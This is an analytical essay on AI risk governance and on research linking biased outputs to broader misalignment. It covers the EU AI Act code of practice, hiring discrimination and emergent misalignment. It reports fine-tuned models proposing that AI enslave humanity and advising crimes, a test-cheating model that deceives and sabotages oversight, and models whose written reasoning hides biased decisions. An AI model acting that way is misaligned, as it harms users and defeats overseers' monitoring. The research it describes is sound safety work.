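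Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reply that rights law already involves weighing and measuring. European courts assess how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. One court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Even the EU's data protection law, which Hidvegi and colleagues held up as a model, refers to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights. Anti-discrimination law lets employers justify some practices that disadvantage a group, and regulators use numerical thresholds to decide which gaps to scrutinize.

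This reply shows that rights and numbers are compatible, but it doesn't make every tolerance acceptable. Rights advocates can accept a regulator using a threshold to decide which gaps to investigate, while rejecting an employer who treats one as permission and tells a rejected applicant that 500 racist decisions a year are within the limit. They may even need thresholds for investigation, because detecting discrimination by a screener often requires comparing thousands of decisions.

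Who weighs the risks also matters. A court hears from the person affected and can demand a justification, whereas under the AI Act providers assess many of the risks of their own systems and can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of risk gives them the lightest duties. The provider of the improved screener could report a 0.01 per cent chance of a racist rejection per applicant, even though the chance of at least one over a year is practically 100 per cent. A provider could also collect very little data, observe no discrimination and estimate the probability as zero.

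Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how badly a system interferes with a right before they consider how likely the interference is. When a system violates the core of a right, no benefit can outweigh the harm. A risk-based law can therefore contain absolute prohibitions, which rights advocates want most.

The campaigners moved some way towards this compromise. After the Commission published its proposal, Access Now's *Submission to the European Commissions Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called it a workable framework that needed significant changes. That November, a declaration published by Amnesty International (2021) asked the EU to ban emotion recognition and several kinds of biometric categorisation because they posed "an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights". The signatories used the language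 of risk to demand rules that would apply however likely the harm was. Leufer, one of the three Access Now authors, remained unconvinced, and argues in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the move away from rights undermines the Act's protection of them.

### Opposite reasons for a narrow framework

Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, and Chen wants people concerned with real-world harm not to label their work AI safety. Both could accept a frontier safety framework that covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not résumé screeners. Someone who fears diluting safety work would exclude screeners so that developers concentrate on the gravest dangers, while a rights advocate would exclude them so that no company can treat an applicant's right to equal treatment as one more risk to reduce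 to a level it finds acceptable.

Defenders of narrow frameworks and rights advocates would disagree about what is needed besides a safety framework. A defender of narrow frameworks could accept Kyle's removal of bias from the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute as long as the institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. A rights advocate would ask what the remaining programmes could make an employer do. The two programmes Kyle cited don't give a rejected applicant a legal claim.

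Some critics of safety language would reject even a narrow risk framework that leaves out fairness. Gebru and colleagues, for example, object to the priorities behind such a framework. They still share some practical aims with people who worry about catastrophe. Bengio argues that both groups want governments to oversee AI companies and that infighting between them makes such oversight less likely. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues asked for disclosure of training data, which would help auditors look for skewed hiring records and check whether a developer had removed instructions for making weapons.

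## Whether discrimination can be a catastrophic, systemic or structural risk

### Adding up small losses

Suppose that 3 million people from a disadvantaged group each send one job application a year through a résumé screener. Of these applicants, 48 per cent get an interview, compared with 50 per cent of similarly qualified people from another group. At equal rates, 60,000 more people in the disadvantaged group would get an interview each year (3,000,000 × (0.50 − 0.48) = 60,000). If the applications are spread evenly over 10,000 employers, each employer handles 300 of them and interviews about six fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would at equal rates.

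A threshold based on victims per incident misses this loss. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. If a framework applied the same number to lost interviews and treated each employer's hiring as one incident, a shortfall of six would be far below the threshold. The total across the whole population would be 60,000. The result also depends on what counts as an incident. If all 10,000 employers use one vendor's model, a regulator could treat the release of that model as a single incident that caused the loss of 60,000 interviews.

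Road traffic has the same structure. It kills more than a million people a year worldwide, although very few crashes kill as many as 50. Governments set targets for the yearly total because a rule about large crashes would not cover most of the deaths.

Population measures also have faults. The loss in the hiring example is 5,000 interviews a month or 600,000 a decade, so a threshold means little without a fixed period. Totals can also make trivial harms look like catastrophes. A badly designed web form that takes an extra minute from each of 3 million people wastes 50,000 hours.

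### Whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one

Philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh one severe harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should do so however large the audience is, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that enough headaches could outweigh a death, and points out that people already accept speed limits that lead to some deaths because they are convenient for many drivers. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) takes a middle position, on which a smaller harm counts against a greater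 one only if it is serious enough relative to it.

If one death is as bad as 10,000 lost interviews, someone who adds up harms will regard the 60,000 lost interviews as equivalent to six deaths. Scanlon's reasoning suggests that the interviews don't outweigh even one death. Voorhoeve's view probably implies the same when each person misses one interview, but it might not when people cannot find work for years.

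Refusing to add up small harms doesn't automatically favour work on catastrophes, however. A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million raises each living person's chance of survival by one in a million, which is a tiny benefit when judged by what each person can expect to gain beforehand. The benefit becomes large if one adds it up over eight billion people, or if one imagines the catastrophe happening and considers the complaints of those who die. Someone who adds up small benefits when assessing extinction risk needs a reason not to add up small harms when assessing discrimination in hiring.

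The distribution of the losses matters too. A total of 60,000 lost interviews could mean one each for 60,000 people or ten each for 6,000, but only in the second case do the same people lose interviews repeatedly. That is more likely if all employers use the same model.

### When employers share a model

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that it can cause harm even when the shared algorithm is good. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate evaluators. A firm acting alone does better with the algorithm. But if every firm uses it, they all repeat its mistakes, whereas separate evaluators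 would sometimes spot a good candidate whom another firm had missed. Under some conditions, the firms make worse hires overall than if they had all used the less accurate method.

This result is about the quality of the people hired, not directly about discrimination. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) studies the people rejected. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker, and compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. For example, if two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 25 per cent of applicants will be rejected by both. If 40 per cent are in fact rejected by both, universal rejection is 1.6 times as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

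Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike in standard fairness datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The effects were generally stronger for individuals than for groups. A shared model can shut the same people out everywhere without widening the gap between racial groups. In the hiring example, replacing 10,000 separate screeners with one shared screener could leave the gap at two points and the total at 60,000 while concentrating the losses on fewer people.

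*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, argues that an arbitrary decision by one employer, such as rejecting a candidate because of a quirk in the software, is not usually a moral problem in itself, because the candidate can try elsewhere. It becomes one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the quirk can then exclude the candidate from a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. The argument applies to anyone the software misjudges, whether or not they belong to a protected group.

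In more recent work, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and argue that a quick analogy with agriculture does not prove it is bad. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result. They add that some considerations about people's agency favour a single algorithm, while others favour a variety. One reason for doubt is that a person can take only one job, so even if every employer ranks candidates identically, those who miss out on their first choice move down the list. Rejection by every employer is a more serious danger where applicants greatly outnumber jobs, or where employers discard everyone below a fixed score instead of continuing down the ranking.

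*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports a mathematical limit on how much total welfare one kind of hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice or their own interests. Monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, although other models remain to be studied. But a small loss of total welfare can still include large losses for a few people, such as the 6,000 who lose ten interviews each, because a job that one applicant loses usually goes to another.

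Hiring discrimination is partly a structural risk when 10,000 employers rely on one model, but that reliance also lets the vendor close the gap between groups for every employer at once.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known large case comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their claims for a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model that learned from past claims and scored new ones for the likelihood of errors or fraud. One of the indicators was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

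The model selected claims for closer inspection, but officials stopped payments and set debts, under strict rules that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill or could not produce a document, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused many of them an ordinary repayment plan after labelling their mistakes as deliberate or grossly negligent. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores.

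Officials also chose some families to investigate without using the model. A team looking for organised fraud investigated a childminding agency and cut off the benefits of several hundred of its clients, many of whom had a migrant background. Totals for the scandal include both families the model flagged and families officials found in other ways, so they don't show how many families the model harmed.

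If the rules had been proportionate, a parent flagged by the model would have faced an unfair inspection and perhaps a small repayment. If officials had applied the same harsh rules to claims chosen at random, they would still have ruined families, but a smaller share of them would have been foreign nationals. The model therefore affected which families were harmed, but the severity of the harm depended mostly on the rules. An audit of the model's scores alone could have exposed the discrimination without preventing the debts.

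A parliamentary inquiry condemned the whole system in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000, or about €1.2 billion in total before any further compensation. That amount alone is on the scale California uses to define catastrophic risk. But the harm came from years of separate human decisions, so it would not meet the rest of the definition. It also required only a fairly simple scoring model, not advanced AI.

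### From accumulated harms to existential catastrophe

The Dutch scandal brought down a government, but the state survived. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether many such disruptions could together do something worse. Existential risk usually suggests a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, on which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. The argument runs as follows:

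1. AI causes many harms that are serious but not existential. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination and hate speech alongside manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks and other malicious uses, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance, and environmental and economic damage.
2. These harms interact and build up, gradually weakening democratic institutions, markets and the trust between people.
3. Once these systems are fragile enough, a modest shock can start a chain of failures, because each system depends on the others.
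4. The failures reinforce one another until civilisation collapses irreversibly.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, sorting risks by the severity of single events can mislead. A framework that covers only events such as a takeover or a pandemic could miss a slower route to the same outcome. Kasirzadeh notes that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not consider as existentially serious. On this hypothesis, the harms that concern Gebru can be early stages of those that worry Hinton.

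The first two steps are plausible for discrimination. People who learn that the tax office singled them out by nationality have good reason to trust it less. They may then avoid claiming benefits, or believe false stories about the state more readily. Discrimination would then make misinformation more effective, which is the kind of interaction Kasirzadeh describes.

The argument that discrimination could lead to irreversible collapse is much weaker. South Africa under apartheid and the southern United States under segregation discriminated for decades, and far more severely than a résumé screener does. Those regimes did terrible harm, but civilisation did not collapse, and political movements eventually ended both. Severe discrimination has contributed to rebellions and civil wars elsewhere, but societies can usually recover from these over time, which by definition they cannot do after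 an existential catastrophe.

Discrimination can also prompt institutions to correct it. In the Dutch case, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament uncovered the harm, and the government resigned shortly before an election. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could reply that these institutions worked because other AI harms had not yet damaged them. That reply is reasonable, but it locates most of the danger in damage to the press, courts and elections, with discrimination as one contributor among several.

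Suppose, for illustration, that widespread discrimination by AI has a 20 per cent chance of seriously weakening institutions, that this weakness has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a cascade of failures, and that the cascade has a 1 per cent chance of being global and permanent. The product is one in 5,000, which would be an alarming probability for the end of civilisation. But the result depends heavily on the last two numbers, for which there is almost no evidence. Changing the final one from 1 per cent to one in a million would make the product one in 50 million. A developer would also need to know how much reducing discrimination alone would lower the probability.

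Kasirzadeh does not claim that discrimination alone would end civilisation, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Her definition of an existential catastrophe also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, so a government that used AI to enforce a permanent caste system might meet it even if civilisation did not collapse. That outcome would require surveillance and lasting political control, though, and a two-point gap in interviews is very weak evidence that anyone is close to achieving it.

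The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives governments a reason to monitor how AI harms interact, and some reason to include discrimination among those harms. It does not yet support treating biased hiring as an existential risk in its own right, or delaying a model's release on that ground.

### What the EU's AI Act means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks", which need not involve a collapse or a minimum number of deaths. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society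 as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so a hiring model could meet the second condition. If thousands of employers rely on it, it could also meet the third. The first condition is harder to meet, because even a crude scoring formula can discriminate. Nevertheless, Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies, among the concerns identified in international work on these models. Recitals help courts interpret EU legislation but do not override its articles.

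The Act left the details to a code of practice, which providers may sign as one way to show that they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, among them Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical measures against risk. In drafting the code, the experts had to decide whether discrimination belonged on the list of systemic risks that every signatory must address.

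### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of six systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. It also listed bias as a characteristic of models that could give rise to systemic risk.

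The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, still complained that the list concentrated on theoretical safety risks at the expense of current, well-evidenced risks to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, likewise warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that better-evidenced risks would probably receive too few resources.

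The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, divided the risks into two tiers. It kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in the upper tier, which signatories had to treat as systemic. Privacy violations and several other threats to fundamental rights went into a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which led some later accounts to say, incorrectly, that the draft made discrimination optional. The discrimination entry described something close to the résumé screener, because it covered models used widely in high-stakes automated decisions or built into many other products that inherit their discriminatory patterns. It excluded intentional misuse, so it covered an unintended gap but not an employer who deliberately used a model to reject a group.

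The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, removed discrimination from the mandatory list of risks. The list now had four entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The draft moved "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". The mandatory list still covered a small part of the subject, because the entry on manipulation mentioned exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or religion.

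"Optional" is slightly imprecise, because under the third draft a provider still had to select a risk from the appendix if it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the provider itself decided whether a risk met these conditions. The drafters also required risk tiers, including a level of unacceptable risk, only for the four listed risks.

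### High-impact capabilities

The drafters said they had changed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, following the wording of Article 3(65). They also said that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection law and its rules for large online platforms. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from digital rights, children's and other organisations, an accompanying explainer defended the draft as making compliance easy for companies that already had similar safety frameworks.

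CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed the first reason. A model already has to pass a technical threshold before the systemic-risk rules apply to it. CDT argued that the draft added a second condition by requiring each risk to arise from the capabilities that put the model over that threshold. CDT wanted providers to consider reach as well, since a model that thousands of companies build on can amplify an old harm without creating a new one. In the hiring example, the two-point gap may be no wider than it was with older software, but one model can now produce it at 10,000 employers.

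CDT also disputed the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to capability. It cited research in which larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence against the idea that bias disappears as models improve, but weaker evidence that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because smaller ones can show prejudice too.

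The answer depends on how strictly "specific" is read. If it means that only the most advanced models can create the risk, discrimination fails the test. But several of the four mandatory risks would probably fail too, because people manipulated one another and broke into computers long before such models existed. The drafters' descriptions of those risks refer to doing such things on a larger scale, with more sophistication or with less expertise. A supporter of including discrimination can argue that it should be judged the same way. Older screening software needed a separate design for each kind of job, whereas a general-purpose model can read almost any résumé for almost any employer. That generality is a capability, and it allows discrimination on a larger scale. The drafters could answer that a cheap, mediocre model can read résumés too, and that the harm then comes from how widely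 a model is used. Whether the capability argument succeeds would depend on how much more widely the most advanced models can be used than weaker ones.

The joint letter argued from the legislators' intentions, citing an earlier cross-party letter in which members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the Act rejected the drafters' interpretation. Their view deserves weight as evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it cannot settle the matter, because the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is in the Act they agreed on.

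The two sides also disagreed about who is best placed to act. Defenders of the third draft said that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build hiring tools should deal with them. The organisations behind the joint letter replied that choices made while training a model also matter, and that the Act gives the model's provider duties regardless of what others must do. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to engines, saying that governments regulate the safety of an engine instead of separately certifying every car built around it. The comparison holds only if the discrimination comes from the model and not from how each employer sets it up.

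CDT argued that other EU laws would not fill the gap, since many of them apply to finished AI systems or large platforms, not to model providers. It also objected that the draft didn't require external assessors to examine any systemic risks beyond those the provider had selected, so a provider that left out discrimination would not receive an independent assessment of it.

Other critics wanted a shorter mandatory list. In March 2025 Hugging Face wrote that cyber offence was the only one of the four mandatory risks that developers could measure and reduce with established methods, and suggested making the other three optional. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, a remark that reflected the models of early 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed. But its complaint about measurement points to an inconsistency. The drafters clearly did not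 choose the mandatory risks by ease of measurement, since they made bias optional when researchers had many tests for it and kept loss of control mandatory when tests for it were still immature.

### The final code

The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, kept the same four mandatory risks. Every signatory must assess these "specified systemic risks", which do not include discrimination.

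The final text gives discrimination a firmer place in the search for further risks than the third draft, which had providers consider the appendix "as appropriate". Signatories must now compile a list of risks that could be systemic, drawing on five types that include risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of the examples they "will draw upon". They must also consider possible sources of risk, including "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the final code as requiring four assessments and expecting providers to identify other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

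Discrimination may not get a full assessment even if it is on the initial list, because the provider next checks each risk against three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). The first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The final code reflects CDT's argument about reach by listing growth with a model's reach as a "contributing" characteristic, but reach alone cannot make a risk systemic.

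Suppose one provider's model underlies the screeners at all 10,000 employers, and the employers are in the EU. The provider should put discrimination on its initial list of risks. It would struggle to deny that the effect can spread at scale, and 60,000 lost interviews a year is plausibly a significant impact. If it also accepts that the risk is specific to the model's capabilities, it has to analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it before putting the model on the market. If it concludes that any ordinary model could have produced the same gap, it can stop after the first stage. The provider makes that judgement before release, but it must report to the EU's AI Office on how it carried out the process, and the Office can question the judgement.

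## Whether biased and toxic outputs share causes with more dangerous failures

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a single field depends partly on how closely AI harms are connected. If racist insults and attempts at sabotage arise from the same part of a model, a developer can test for and repair both together, and a framework that excludes the insults loses an easily obtained warning of sabotage. If they arise separately, a developer could remove every insult without changing the risk of sabotage.

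Two failures share a cause if a single change to the training data, the model's internal workings or its instructions affects both. They share only a method if the same technique works on both but a developer has to apply it to each separately. For example, a doctor can use X-rays to find a broken wrist or pneumonia, but treating one does not treat the other.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw.

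The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model, according to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

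In the usual scoring method, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Betley and colleagues found the effect in other models too, including one from Alibaba, but according to a Nature Asia press release, it remained unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

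### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training on data other than code could produce the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible, so the effect isn't simply the loss of that training.

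The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a very large stock. Wang and colleagues used one with 2.1 million features, in four steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was while the model answered 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
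2. They "steered" the original model by adding each of these features to its activations, to see whether it started giving misaligned answers.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect that left at least 90 per cent of answers coherent, and checked that subtracting them from the misaligned models made those models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, to work out what it represented.

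The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), especially those that have the model play a character. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its original training text to write as many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about brakes, so training the model on that advice makes it write more like a villain in other ways too.

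The best evidence that toxic output and more dangerous behaviour can share a cause is a feature that responds to abusive speech and also makes an ordinary model recommend crimes when researchers turn it up. The feature can also give an early warning. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers did not appear until 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. One repair also worked across many kinds of bad answer. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5 per cent.

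But a polite model can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model too, so monitoring the feature might have revealed a problem that the main test missed.

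### Replications and limits

Researchers reproduced emergent misalignment in several other models in 2026. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then steered the trained model towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model's activations. Its honesty score rose above the original model's, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21 and 24 per cent. Dishonesty and malicious advice therefore overlap only partly.

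In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for features in four models with publicly downloadable weights. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation would predict.

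*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering training text about AI did not prevent misalignment. Its four models were originally trained on different material about AI, including one on a filtered version, and all four became misaligned after further training on each of three sets of bad advice. If villains in the training text are the problem, filtering them out might still help, as in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bombs, because filtering only text about AI may leave plenty of human villains.

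The effect of harmful text also depends heavily on how a model encounters it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight examples of bad advice into a prompt instead of training on them. When they presented the examples as demonstrations of how to answer, 32 to 34 per cent of the graded answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 1 per cent when they presented the same text as documents.

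Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in one model but doubted that it is so easy to reverse. At first, training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to reverse it and even protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. OpenAI's repair with 120 examples may also be less general than it looked.

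Rao and colleagues also found no strong increase in compliance with plainly harmful requests. Their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from helping someone who asks for a weapon. A developer whose model starts giving such answers cannot assume that it has also become more useful to terrorists.

Most of this research scores misalignment as a single rate, which gives little information about discrimination. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that separately scores eight behaviours, including discrimination, abusive content, deception and help with weapons of mass destruction. Across eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data, they found that models with similar overall rates could score very differently on individual behaviours. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect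 as broad but uneven across test questions. A rise in toxic output is thus a reason to test for discrimination and weapons assistance, but it cannot replace those tests.

The scoring rules that Domingues and colleagues use also point to a practical difference between toxicity and discrimination. Refusing is a good response to a request for a slur or a nerve agent, so the benchmark counts it as safe. For discrimination, it excludes refusals because they leave no answer to assess. Training a model to refuse more often can reduce both slurs and weapons advice, but a résumé screener has to assess applicants to be useful, so refusing doesn't make it fair.

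Bias can also appear when the training data contains no bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then tested them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Failure rates rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent on gender equality, and from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent on privacy. Biased answers and privacy violations can therefore both result from a model applying learned behaviour in the wrong setting.

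### Prejudice behind polite answers

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked what the writers were like. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared how likely each model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" after each version.

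"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words including "passionate" and "intelligent". Given text in African American English with no mention of race, it favoured words including "suspicious" and "aggressive". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standardized American English. For defendants guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second.

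Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make them less offensive, but such training did not help with this prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored how favourable the words each model associated with African Americans were, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the score rose from −0.2 to 1.0. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the score barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

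Insults and dialect prejudice probably both come from web text, but the same methods do not reduce both. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because people who filter data and rate answers recognise open racism more easily than covert racism. The models they studied date from 2023 or earlier, and their test of court decisions was unrealistic because it relied on a single tweet. Their results still show that a developer can make a model sound less racist without making its decisions fairer.

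Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found something similar in newer models. They told the models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender, such as the name. In simple tests there was almost no bias. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

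Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The dialect prejudice ran in the opposite direction, so the idea that models simply absorb society's racism and then hide it does not explain both results. Perhaps a name triggers a model's favourable open associations and a dialect triggers its hostile hidden ones. The company descriptions do not seem to explain the gap, because it persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed all the language about diversity from one of them.

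The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender and always gave neutral-sounding reasons for the decision. This weakness matters beyond hiring because developers also read models' reasoning to look for deception and sabotage.

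Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the model's activations. They averaged the activations for texts about two groups and used the difference between the averages, after some rescaling, to find a direction u that is associated with race. They then found b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

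v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If one résumé has a value of 5 along the race direction, another has 1 and the midpoint is 3, both end up at 3. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. They did the same for gender.

The edit kept gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one, in the four open-weight models tested. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college affiliation. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others.

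Researchers steer a model towards honesty in the same basic way, by finding a direction in its activations and shifting the activations along it. Someone who learns the technique on hiring bias can use it on deception. But each problem needs its own direction, and a successful edit for race is not evidence that the model has become more honest. Researchers could test directly for a shared cause by suppressing the toxic persona feature and checking whether the hiring gap shrinks.

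### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, Musk had promoted an update that was supposed to improve its answers significantly, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI apologised and blamed a different change. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its statement that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The code was active for 16 hours and, xAI said, was independent of the underlying language model. The Decoder, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, adds that an old instruction had slipped into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives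 a chatbot. It led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering.

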